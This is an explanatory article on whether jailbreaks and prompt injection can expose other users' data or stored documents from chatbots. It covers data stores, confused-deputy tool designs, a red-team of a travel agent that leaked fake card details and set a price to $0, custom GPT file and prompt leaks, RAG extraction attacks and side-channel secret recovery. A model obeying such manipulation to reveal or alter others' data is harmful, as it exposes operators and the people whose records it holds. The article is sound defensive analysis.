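# Whether jailbreaks can extract other users' data or stored documents from a large language model

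## Where a chatbot's data is kept

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and ordinary software around it that handles accounts, conversations and files. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and companies that build products on it add their own instructions. A jailbreak is input written to make the model produce output it was trained or instructed to refuse. Many people fear that a jailbreak could also let someone read what other people have typed or uploaded.

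The fear that a jailbreak could expose other users' data is understandable, given what people tell chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. *The Typing Cure* (2024) interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One participant feared that if she ever held a public position, someone might find her chat logs and stigmatize her for having harmed herself. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Just over a quarter had tried to make a chatbot output something it had refused, mostly out of curiosity, for fun or to get particular information. More than half of all respondents did not know that companies may use their chats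 to improve models.

Users have very different ideas about where their text is kept. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Others thought that the model trains on their chats and might then reveal them to other users. A few described a process that extracts key points and stores them separately, and many admitted that they had no clear idea. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier research in which users assumed that ChatGPT works like a search engine. If it searched everybody's conversations, a successful jailbreak would be a data breach. Whether it does depends on how the system processes a message to produce an answer.

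### One request, step by step

When someone opens yesterday's conversation and asks a follow-up question, the service first has to establish who is asking. A gateway checks the login and ties the request to an account, much as webmail does. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of hosted models, places this check in a separate layer from the software that runs the model and the software that assembles the model's input. A related check, access control, is also ordinary code and decides which data a user's request may reach.

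The software then loads the earlier messages from a database, because the model has kept nothing from yesterday. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes part of the system behind ChatGPT, which uses PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database. A single server takes all the writes, nearly 50 copies serve reads, and OpenAI is gradually moving write-heavy work to another system, Azure Cosmos DB. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead holds the conversation itself and sends the history again with every request. In both designs the model receives the whole exchange each time, so one of Zhang and Ma's interviewees was about right to describe memory as "the stacking of text content".

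Next the software builds the context, which is all the text the model gets for this request. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of any tools, the earlier messages and the new question. If the application has a document collection, the software may also search it for passages related to the question and add them to the context. This step is called retrieval, and the whole arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OpenAI's interface labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). But Zhou and colleagues point out that the operator's instructions, the user's words and a stranger's web page all end up as "merely tokens in the same sequence", and that nothing inside current models enforces the ranking.

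A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the software replaces with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks a token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, and the answer grows in this way until a token comes up that marks the end. Each step computes

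P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens in the context, including whatever part of the answer already exists, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Much of what follows turns on this expression, because information can enter it in only two ways. A stranger's home address can appear in the output if it is somewhere in the context or if the weights encode it. Otherwise the model has made up an address, which might be right by luck.

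A model's output is sometimes a request to use a tool. For example, a coding agent's model may output a command to list the files in a folder. The agent software runs the command, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. Bolin notes that this can happen hundreds of times before the user sees a reply. Similarly, when a chatbot "looks in" a calendar, the model generates a text request, and other software opens the calendar with whatever permissions that software has. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, nearly a quarter of the people who used chatbots at work had given one access to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email.

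Once the answer is complete, the software saves it to the conversation's record and drops the context. The next message starts the process over.

### The places where data can sit

The table compares the places where a chatbot's data is kept. The request has already passed through most of them. The time limits in the table come from OpenAI's *Your data*, which covers the company's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. The ChatGPT app and other providers have their own time limits.

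| Place | Who writes to it | How long the data lasts | Can the model read it during a request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training | As long as the model is in use | Yes, in the sense that every answer is computed from them |
| Context | The application, anew for each request | One request | Yes, all of it |
| Chat history | The application, after each message | Until someone deletes it | Only what software copies into the context |
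| Uploaded files and search indexes | Users and operators | Until someone deletes them | Only what software copies into the context |
| Saved "memory" | The application, often when the model calls a memory tool | Until someone deletes it | Only what software copies into the context |
| Provider logs | The provider's monitoring software | Up to 30 days by default | No |
| Temporary caches | The software that runs the model | Up to 24 hours | Not as text, though the model can reuse the calculations in them |

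**Weights.** The fear that a model will "absorb" a user's data is about its weights, the numbers that control how strongly each unit in its network affects the others it connects to. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that these numbers start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully. After that they normally don't change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe the models under today's agents as "frozen at deployment". An uploaded file goes into a data store and, in whole or in part, into the context. Neither the file nor anything the user types enters the weights at that moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* likewise treats a chatbot's recall of a user's name as a lookup in the context.

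*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two routes, prompt and weights, differ. The researchers invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, and questioned a small open model about them. Under lenient grading, the model got 4% of the answers right on its own and 91% when the relevant fact was pasted into the prompt, with its weights unchanged. Putting the facts into the weights took a separate round of training for each one, and the results were patchy. After twenty rounds, under strict grading, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if the training had repeated the same statement, and 46% if it had used varied examples.

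However, a model can retain traces of a fact even when it fails to answer questions about it. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, O'Neill and colleagues found that it typically kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the fact's wording. Nobody has a way to remove a document from a model's weights that is as simple as deleting it from a database.

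Freezing a released model's weights is a practice that developers could abandon. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which presents models that update their own weights in use, gives a good reason why they mostly haven't: a released model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. If the weights change, the approvals no longer apply. A provider can also collect chats now and train a later model on them. One user's conversation can enter the later model's weights this way, but it does so through a separate training process, not during the conversation itself.

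The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which covers both input and output. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter stand-in. Even a large window holds only a tiny fraction of what a big service stores, so the model does not have everyone's chats in its context with a rule against mentioning them. Another user's chat is in the context only if software put it there.

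**Data stores.** A data store is any database, file collection or search index outside the model from which software can copy text into the context. Chat histories, uploaded files and saved memories are all data stores, and the model has access only to what the software fetches from them. *HackedGPT*, a report by the security company Tenable, found that ChatGPT appends saved memories to the system prompt, so private details from old conversations can be in the context even when the current question is unrelated.

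This sort of memory can easily be mistaken for learning. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a memory system, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a store of written lessons from its past failures on a set of banking tasks. Its success rate rose from about 25% to about 40% without any change to its weights. The store also makes each lesson available to every agent that connects to it, across different users, with separate domains for groups that should not share. The store's setup, not the model, therefore determines whether one person's notes can end up in another person's context. Keeping users or customers apart on a shared service is generally called isolation.

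Data often remains stored for some time after a user deletes it. OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove conversations that business customers delete, and longer where the law requires it, according to its *Response to NYT data demands*. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Position* that a US federal court imposed such a requirement in May 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. They also report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of training.

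**Logs and caches.** OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse, and these may contain full prompts and responses. An intruder or a court could want these sensitive records, but the software that answers a user's question does not need to consult them. Mireshghallah and Li classify privacy incidents partly by the model's role, and they label leaks of whole transcripts through a compromised provider "Model not directly involved". Someone who has the database password can read the transcripts without a jailbreak. Caches hold intermediate calculations from recent requests, which can be reused when a new context begins with the same tokens as an earlier one.

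### Two ways to manipulate a model

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, a habit that the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) has complained about. A prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction although the operator did not intend it as one. It is indirect when it arrives inside something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. *SoK* (2026), a study that maps such attacks, separates the terms by saying that a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by how it works. The two overlap. A user who tricks a customer-service bot into reciting its confidential system prompt has injected an instruction, and has also obtained output that the bot's instructions told it to refuse. (*SoK* would call this only an injection, because it reserves "jailbreak" for attacks on a model's safety training.)

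For the safety of other people's data, the more useful distinction is who the attacker is. Zhou and colleagues observe that research on jailbreaks usually assumes a malicious user and an honest provider. Research on prompt injection usually assumes a harmless user and a malicious third party, who may never log in to the service. A malicious user starts with the data that the service will fetch for that user's own account. Someone who plants an instruction in an email starts with no data, but the model may follow the instruction while the victim's files are in its context. In both cases, the question for the weights, the context, the data stores, the logs and the caches is whether a manipulated model can reveal the data they hold.

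## What a jailbreak changes and what it does not

A successful jailbreak gets past a refusal. It does not log the attacker in to anybody else's account. The argument that a jailbreak alone cannot reveal another user's file runs as follows:

1. The text a model produces depends only on its weights, its context and chance.
2. A jailbreak changes the context, and so the model's behaviour, but it grants no new permissions.
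3. Another user's file is normally in neither the weights nor the attacker's context.
4. So a jailbreak alone cannot reveal that file.

To see why the conclusion follows, imagine a stranger's medical letter that mentions diabetes, and suppose that someone edits it to mention asthma instead. Call the letter s, the attacker's context c and the weights θ. If the letter is not in c and played no part in training, then for every possible output y

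P(y | c, θ, s) = P(y | c, θ)

The edit leaves the probability of every output unchanged, whatever the attacker types. The model may still answer "diabetes" because the illness is common, and it will probably do so more often if the attacker mentions insulin. But that answer is a guess, because the model would give it just as often after the edit.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise follows from how a model generates text, but it covers only that text. Ordinary software also shows users conversation titles, files and search results, and if it mixes up two accounts, one person can see another's data even when the model is working correctly. Data can also leak without an attack. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports 53 cases in which the company's own agents accidentally posted users' photos.

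A jailbreak grants no permissions, because permissions are stored in account systems and databases that typing into a chat does not edit. It can still give an attacker access if the model's context contains login credentials. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives an example in which an operator puts a tool's credentials in the system prompt, and an attacker obtains the prompt and uses them for other purposes. A very general tool, such as one that runs any command on a computer, is also dangerous, because a manipulated model may use it to find files or passwords that nobody meant to expose. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends narrow tools instead, such as one that can only write files.

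The premise most likely to fail is that another user's file is in neither the model's weights nor its context, because that depends on how each service works. A developer may have trained the model on the file, and the model may have memorised it. The builder of a custom chatbot may have uploaded documents that its users can get it to output. A fault may put one customer's text into another customer's request.

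Tools need more care, because they add to the context while the model is working. If cₖ is the context before the model's k-th tool request and yₖ is that request, the next context is

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + yₖ + f(yₖ, u)

where f is the software that carries out the request, u is the set of permissions it uses, and + means adding text to the end. A jailbreak can change yₖ to any request that the model is able to write. Unless a password leaks or the tool itself has a flaw, it changes neither f nor u. In the worst case, then, a jailbreak brings out everything that the tools would return to somebody who could operate them directly. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the same worst case to judge how much harm a prompt injection could do.

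Accounts of AI leaks often treat these failures as the same. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* opens with a user who receives a snippet of someone else's contract, a developer who finds private access keys in a public model, and Samsung employees who paste secret source code into ChatGPT. The contract could have come from the model's weights or a mix-up between accounts, or the model could have made it up. The keys probably came from training text. The Samsung employees gave their code to the provider themselves, which did not require the model to reveal anything.

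### A clinic's booking assistant

Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website, and a patient wants to find out why a neighbour is seeing a psychiatrist. The patient has a jailbreak that always works, so the model will write whatever the patient asks for. What the patient can learn depends on how the clinic has connected the model to its records.

In the simplest design, the chatbot has no connection to patient records. The context holds the opening hours, a list of doctors and the system prompt. The jailbreak can produce medical advice the clinic had forbidden, rude remarks about the doctors, or the system prompt, but not the neighbour's record, because no software ever fetches it.

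A more useful assistant can look up appointments. The clinic gives the model a tool, `my_appointments()`, that has no field for a name or patient number. When the model calls it, the clinic's server identifies the patient from the login and retrieves only that patient's appointments. Even if the model repeats the call or adds the neighbour's number to it, the server still returns the appointments of the person who logged in. A jailbreak might reveal something in the patient's own record that the clinic would rather explain in person, such as a doctor's note, if the tool returns notes.

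Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends that the model act with the specific user's permissions, not with "a broader, potentially administrative app-level account". OWASP adds that the systems behind the model's tools should check every request against their own rules instead of relying on the model to decide what it is allowed to do.

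Suppose the clinic builds the tool as `appointments(patient_number)`. The tool connects to the database through a single account that can read every record, and the system prompt instructs the model to look up only the patient it is talking to. For an honest patient, this assistant behaves exactly like the one that uses the login. With the jailbreak, the model calls the tool with the neighbour's number, the server returns the record, and the model writes it out. Of the three designs, only this one lets the jailbreak reach the neighbour's record. The database received a valid request from a valid account, so nobody had to break into it. OWASP lists the same fault, with the example of a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everybody's.

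For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making AI agents without writing code, and gave it a file of fake customers with fake credit card details. According to SecurityBrief UK, their instructions required the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing anything or changing a booking. They also chose a lookup that fetches one booking at a time by reservation number, expecting this to limit each user to one booking. But the agent could use the lookup repeatedly, and when the researchers asked about three reservation numbers, it returned all three bookings, including the card details. It also cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because its permission to edit bookings covered the price.

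Tenable presents the exercise as a prompt injection, but its researchers got past the instruction to verify identity and obtained the card details with what they call "a straightforward prompt". The test shows that fetching one record at a time does not protect other people's data if the user can choose whose record to fetch. Because the researchers built the agent themselves, the test is not evidence of how many real businesses have one like it.

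A server that takes the user's identity from the login can still give one user access to several people's records. A parent may book for a child, and a receptionist needs to see everyone's appointments. The clinic can store these relationships in its database and have the server check them. A receptionist who jailbreaks the assistant then gets only what the ordinary booking screen would show. A patient who hides instructions in a message to the receptionist poses a different problem, because the assistant processes that message with the receptionist's wide access.

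### Why an instruction is not access control

The clinic's sentence in the system prompt and the check on its server can express the same rule, but they work differently. The server compares the number in the record with the number from the login and returns nothing if they differ. This comparison doesn't use the conversation, so no wording can affect the result. The instruction makes the model less likely to request the wrong record, but it is only text in the context, and other text can make that request more likely again.

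A low probability is not much comfort when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that the instruction holds in 99.9% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds. On the other side, the clinic can watch for a run of failed requests, which David C recommends as a way to catch an attack in its early stages.

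OWASP gives an example very similar to the clinic's instruction, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse any request for information about another user. It advises treating a system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control, and enforcing permissions outside the model in a "deterministic, auditable manner". The 2026 edition of OWASP's list seems slightly less strict. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorization. That allows an instruction as a second layer, which may well prevent some accidental disclosures.

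Developers train models to give genuine instructions priority over other text, which helps, but probably not enough. David C counts this training among the methods that try to impose a separation between the two that the technology itself does not have. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database can never run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak aimed at a rule in the system prompt, since the rule and the attack are both text in one context.

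Ordinary access-control code also has bugs, some of them serious. But a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, then test that each login reaches only the right records, whereas nobody can test a model on every sentence a patient might type.

The assistant that accepts any patient number is an example of what computer security calls a **confused deputy**, a program that someone with few permissions tricks into misusing its own greater ones. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer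 named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

Hardy attributed the problem to a program that had authority from two sources and no way to express which one it was using. In the clinic's case, the patient supplies the number and the clinic supplies the permission to read the record. Hardy rejected the idea of making the compiler check file names, partly because someone might have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. Hardy's preferred solution, called a capability, combines the choice of a file with the permission to use it, so a customer can direct the compiler only to files that the customer may use. The login-based lookup works similarly, because the same identity both selects the record and authorises access to it.

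David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that no fix can make it reliably keep its sources of authority apart. The post passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant talking to a patient would then have only the patient's access.

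### Why a convincing record may be an invention

A jailbreak can make a model more likely to invent a private record. Consider again the assistant that has no connection to patient records. If a user asks for a neighbour's record without a jailbreak, the assistant will most likely refuse. A jailbreak makes a refusal less likely but doesn't supply the record, so other replies become more likely, including a made-up record. The model can fill in a date of birth, a common drug at a normal dose and a few medical abbreviations because its training text contained plenty of medical writing. A screenshot of the invented record can be mistaken for evidence of a leak because it looks just like a screenshot of a real one.

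People who report leaks can themselves struggle to tell real data from hallucination. In *Security Flaw in OpenAI GPT-4.1 Exposes Other User Files (or hallucination)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that the API had returned another customer's file. The user acknowledged that it might be a hallucination, but said the "information looks real". Uzonyi's *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026) calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". That paper is about a reported leak that OpenAI's bug bounty programme accepted and marked as fixed.

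Realistic detail is weak evidence that a document is genuine. A model can reproduce a real company's name from its training data or a web search, and it can place a made-up resident on a real street. Figures that do not add up suggest that a document is invented, although real documents contain mistakes too. Getting the same text in several fresh conversations is somewhat better evidence that it is genuine, since invented details tend to change between attempts. However, some services always pick the most likely token, so their models can repeat invented text word for word.

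The strongest evidence is a match with something the model could not have guessed. Testers can arrange this with a canary, a unique fake secret that they plant to see where it turns up. For example, a tester opens two accounts, saves a file containing a random 12-digit number in one, and tries to obtain the number from the other. The chance of guessing it in one attempt is one in a trillion, so a match is close to proof that data crossed between the accounts. To find out how the data crossed, the operator needs logs of which software fetched which file. Tenable's result is convincing for a similar reason. Its researchers had supplied the fake card details, so they could compare the agent's answers with the originals.

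Someone who accidentally comes across what appears to be a stranger's file has no canary to check for. Instead, the operator can search its data stores for the text, or the person named in the file can confirm details that were never public. A leak may be real even if it can't be reproduced later, because a fault that mixes up accounts may last only a few minutes.

### How many people try

Attempts to get round a refusal are common among ordinary users. For the UK survey, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024, a sample close to representative in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the regular users who had tried to get round a refusal, about half had done so several times. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking".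 They did not ask whether anyone had tried to get another person's data.

At least 92% of respondents who used chatbots at work said they never entered bank details, passwords or passport numbers there, though a handful did so often. But 19% of those who used chatbots at work, and 26% of those who used them in their free time, never removed sensitive details from what they entered. People may also share more sensitive data than they reported because, as Grosse and Ebert point out, someone who asks for advice about their own depression may not think of it as sharing sensitive data.

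A company that gives its staff an assistant should therefore expect some of them to try to jailbreak it, mostly without bad intentions. Grosse and Ebert conclude that assistants with access to customer, staff or financial data need technical guardrails that restrict each person to what they need to know and can withstand many attempts. If such a guardrail is another model that screens the text, a persistent employee may eventually get past it too. If the assistant can open the payroll only with the asking employee's permissions, protecting the payroll does not depend on the assistant resisting every attempt.

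Such permissions give less protection to the 12% of workplace users in the survey who had both connected a chatbot to another program and given it material someone else created. Whoever wrote that material may be the attacker, and the chatbot already has the user's own access.

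## Documents a chatbot has been given to read

When a company gives a chatbot its handbook so that customers can ask about it, the software may put any passage of the handbook into any customer's context. An access check doesn't protect the handbook, because every customer passes it. Only the model's training and instructions discourage it from reciting the handbook, and a jailbreak defeats both. The common fear that jailbreaks can extract stored documents is therefore largely right for documents like these.

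The documents at risk are usually the operator's, not other users' uploads. In a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions and files, the builder's files are available in every visitor's conversation. A file that a visitor uploads is available only in that visitor's conversation, so a jailbreak in someone else's doesn't reach it. What users write can still be exposed if an operator adds it to the shared collection. For example, if a company indexes its old support tickets so that the chatbot can reuse the answers, one customer may be able to extract another's complaint.

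### How retrieval picks passages

A large collection doesn't fit into the context, so the software first cuts the documents into passages and stores them in a search index. For each passage, a separate model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists, even if they share few words. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding in the same way and compares it with those of the passages. A common measure is the cosine similarity

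sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (|E(q)| |E(d)|)

where E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |E(q)| is the length of the list if one pictures it as an arrow. A value near 1 means that the two arrows point in almost the same direction.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers instead of the usual hundreds. An employee asks how long new parents can stay at home, and the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). A passage on parental leave has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), and one on travel expenses has (0.1, 0.9). Their similarities to the question are 0.99 and 0.22, so the passage on leave ranks first. The software adds the k highest-ranking passages to the context, where k is a small number the operator chooses, such as 3 or 10. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026),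 a survey of attacks on retrieval, describes this "top-k" search as the standard design.

Top-k search has no minimum score unless the operator sets one. If a user asks about volcanoes and the software searches a staff handbook, it still retrieves the k passages most similar to the question. An attacker can exploit this with a message in which one part steers the search and the other gets the model to repeat the retrieved passages. In an early attack that Tran and colleagues describe, the steering part was a random snippet of text from the web.

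Each message brings out only a few passages, but the attacker can send many. Imagine a collection of n passages from which every question fetches k at random. After m questions, the expected share of the collection that has come up at least once is

1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ

With 1,000 passages and k = 10, this gives 63% after 100 questions and 95% after 300. Real searches retrieve less, because questions on related subjects keep fetching the same passages and some passages are rarely the best match for any question. The more effective attacks therefore choose each new question based on what has already leaked.

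To extract a stored passage, an attack must get the system to fetch it and the model to repeat it. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different passages an attack fetched, as a share of the maximum possible, and, separately, the share of questions for which the model revealed retrieved text. Multiplying the two gave a figure close to the actual leakage. One attack on a collection of company emails fetched between 83% and 88% of the maximum with each of the six main models. Gemini 3 Flash revealed text for 88.5% of the questions, and total leakage was 72.3%. For Qwen3-235B, both figures were 0.5%. A model's refusal can therefore be a real obstacle to this kind of attack, which makes a jailbreak that overcomes it very useful to the attacker.

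### Leaks from custom GPTs

The early evidence came from real products. OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023, and that month *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* reported that the vast majority of those tested could be made to reveal their system prompts and their builders' files. In 2024, Qi and colleagues reported in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* that they had extracted text from the document collections of 25 custom GPTs with at most two questions each. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and another study, GPTs-Filtor, which found that 618 of 1,331 GPTs leaked files. The 3,645 leaked files included a bank's internal audit records.

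To rule out invented answers, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, tried to download the original files. In a catalogue of 651,022 GPTs as of July 2024, 23.79% had files, and the researchers picked 450 of these at random. Success depended almost entirely on whether the builder had switched on Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs in a closed-off computing environment. The researchers got original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs with the tool and from none of the 154 without it.

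With Code Interpreter on, the software places the builder's files in the sandbox. OpenAI had a check that stopped visitors from downloading the stored files, but it didn't cover everything the tool could produce from them. This fault in ordinary software let visitors download files by asking the model. The researchers reported it to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. Of 566 downloaded files the researchers examined, 28.8% were copyrighted, and some were internal forms from a publicly traded company.

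Some of the leaks that Shen and colleagues found didn't involve manipulating the model. OpenAI's servers sent the visitor's browser more than the page displayed, including the titles and sizes of the builder's files. When the GPT searched its files, the servers also sent the full text of many of them. This exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs that the team monitored. The model could not have prevented this, because the servers sent the text separately from its answer.

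OpenAI does not regard all of this as a fault. In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, Marco Figueroa, who manages AI bug bounties at Mozilla, said that people had put their organisations' confidential data into GPTs, believing that not everyone could access it. OpenAI pointed to a warning in the tool for building GPTs that conversations may include the contents of builders' files and that users can download the files when Code Interpreter is on. A builder who reads the warning has no reason to be surprised, but the download check suggests that OpenAI also meant to stop users from simply taking the original files.

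Files attached to one GPT have also been readable from another. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that all the GPTs a user opened around the same time ran in a single container, a sandbox with its own files. A user could open several other people's GPTs, then open one of their own and use it to read all the builders' files. Because the container belonged to one user, this fault exposed the builders' files but not other users' uploads.

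System prompts are about as easy to get. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), between 88.54% and 95.31% of GPTs in each category revealed theirs. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) puts the overall figure at 92.2% of 14,904 GPTs. Most of these leaks probably harm only builders who fear imitators, but leaking a prompt that contains a password could be more harmful.

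### Rebuilding a private collection

In most of the more recent studies, researchers connect a model to a public dataset that stands in for private documents. This avoids exposing real people's records and lets the researchers compare each extracted passage with the original.

In SECRET, an attack built by He and colleagues, one model proposes ways to get round the target's refusals and another scores the results, for up to 20 rounds. The attack then alternates between questions that use random text to find a new area of the collection and variations on a document found there, which reach the neighbouring ones. The researchers tested it on collections of 1,000 entries, drawn either from conversations between patients and doctors or from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. When they ran the same attack on the models without any documents attached, they extracted 0%, so the text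 came from the collection rather than the models' weights.

In *ALDEN* (2026), Lyu, He and colleagues had the attacker keep a running estimate of which topics the collection covers and direct questions toward the least explored ones. In *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), Jica, Verberne and colleagues attacked systems that retrieve pictures and return a picture as the answer. Their attack blends one of the attacker's own images with one that has already leaked and hides the instruction in the result, because attack filters tend to check only typed text.

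| Study | Questions per attack | Highest result | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 300 | 49.4% of 1,000 medical conversations | System prompt forbade disclosure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 88.3% of the most that 200 questions could fetch | None in the main tests |
| Lyu and colleagues | 250 | 711 different passages of email | None in the main tests |
| Jica and colleagues | 2,500 | 611 different radiology images | Attack designed to avoid text filters |

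The results are hard to compare. The 88.3% in LeakDojo is not a share of the whole collection, and the same attack would extract very little of a collection of a million passages. However, an attacker who wants something specific doesn't need the whole collection. When Lyu and colleagues targeted personal details in the emails, with GPT-4 as the model, 93% of the questions extracted at least one detail, such as a phone number. They estimated that asking all 250 questions would cost about two US cents with a cheap commercial model.

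SECRET gives the clearest evidence of what an operator can achieve with a firm instruction, because He and colleagues ran every attack with and without one. When a sentence in the system prompt forbade disclosure, none of the five older attacks extracted a single medical conversation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, but SECRET extracted 34.0% of them from Claude and 45.7% from GPT-4o mini. Without that sentence, SECRET extracted 36.5% and 48.3%, so the instruction made very little difference to an attacker who could adapt to it.

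Leakage also varies by model, but not predictably. The attack that did best in LeakDojo reached 88.3% on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% on the same emails with DeepSeek-V3, where another attack reached 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better tend to leak more (a correlation of 0.58 between leakage and scores on a standard test of instruction-following). This is plausible, since the attack consists of an instruction, but a correlation across 14 or fewer models is not strong evidence. Newer models have since replaced those used in the three studies of text collections, but the correlation gives some reason to doubt that progress alone will solve the problem.

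None of the four studies shows how often such attacks succeed against real businesses, which may limit the number of questions a customer can ask or notice one who asks hundreds of odd ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that few public reports describe real incidents matching their attack, and suggest that this is partly because organisations rarely release the records. But the custom GPT studies tested real products, and most of those were vulnerable to much simpler attacks, so it is hard to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial.

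### Secrets that leak although the model refuses

Even if a model refused every request to recite its context, someone could still learn a secret from its answers to other questions. Each token's probability depends on everything in the context, so a PIN in the system prompt slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated answers.

An attacker who can compute these probabilities can test candidates. Let y₁ to yₙ be some answers that the model has given, and let s be a possible PIN. The attacker puts each s into a copy of the prompt and looks for the one that makes

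log P(y₁ | s) + log P(y₂ | s) + … + log P(yₙ | s)

as large as possible. A single answer is weak evidence. If it is 1.5 times as likely with the true PIN as with a certain wrong one, nobody could be confident about the difference. But twenty such answers together are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret in a model's prompt could be recovered from its answers to unrelated requests. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random numbers. To rule out simple copying, they discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists for each PIN, they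 identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, with 10,000 possibilities for each. For 36 of the 50, the right PIN was among their five best guesses.

The effect is real, but on this evidence it would be a laborious way to steal a PIN. Besides the answers, the attacker needs the model's weights, the exact or approximate wording of the prompt, and the knowledge that the secret is a four-digit number. The answers also have to vary. When the researchers asked for numbers between 1 and 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and their guesses were no better than chance. They also tested two other small models, recovering one of six PINs on one and none of six on the other.

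In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) got further with less access, using only the text of answers from eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they asked directly for the secret, 160 times in all, the models refused every time. They then wrote prompts containing secrets of their own, collected the models' answers to harmless tasks, and trained a small model to work out the digits from those answers. On new secrets, the small model recovered every two-digit number from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got 82% of four-digit numbers exactly right on Opus and 44% on Gemini.

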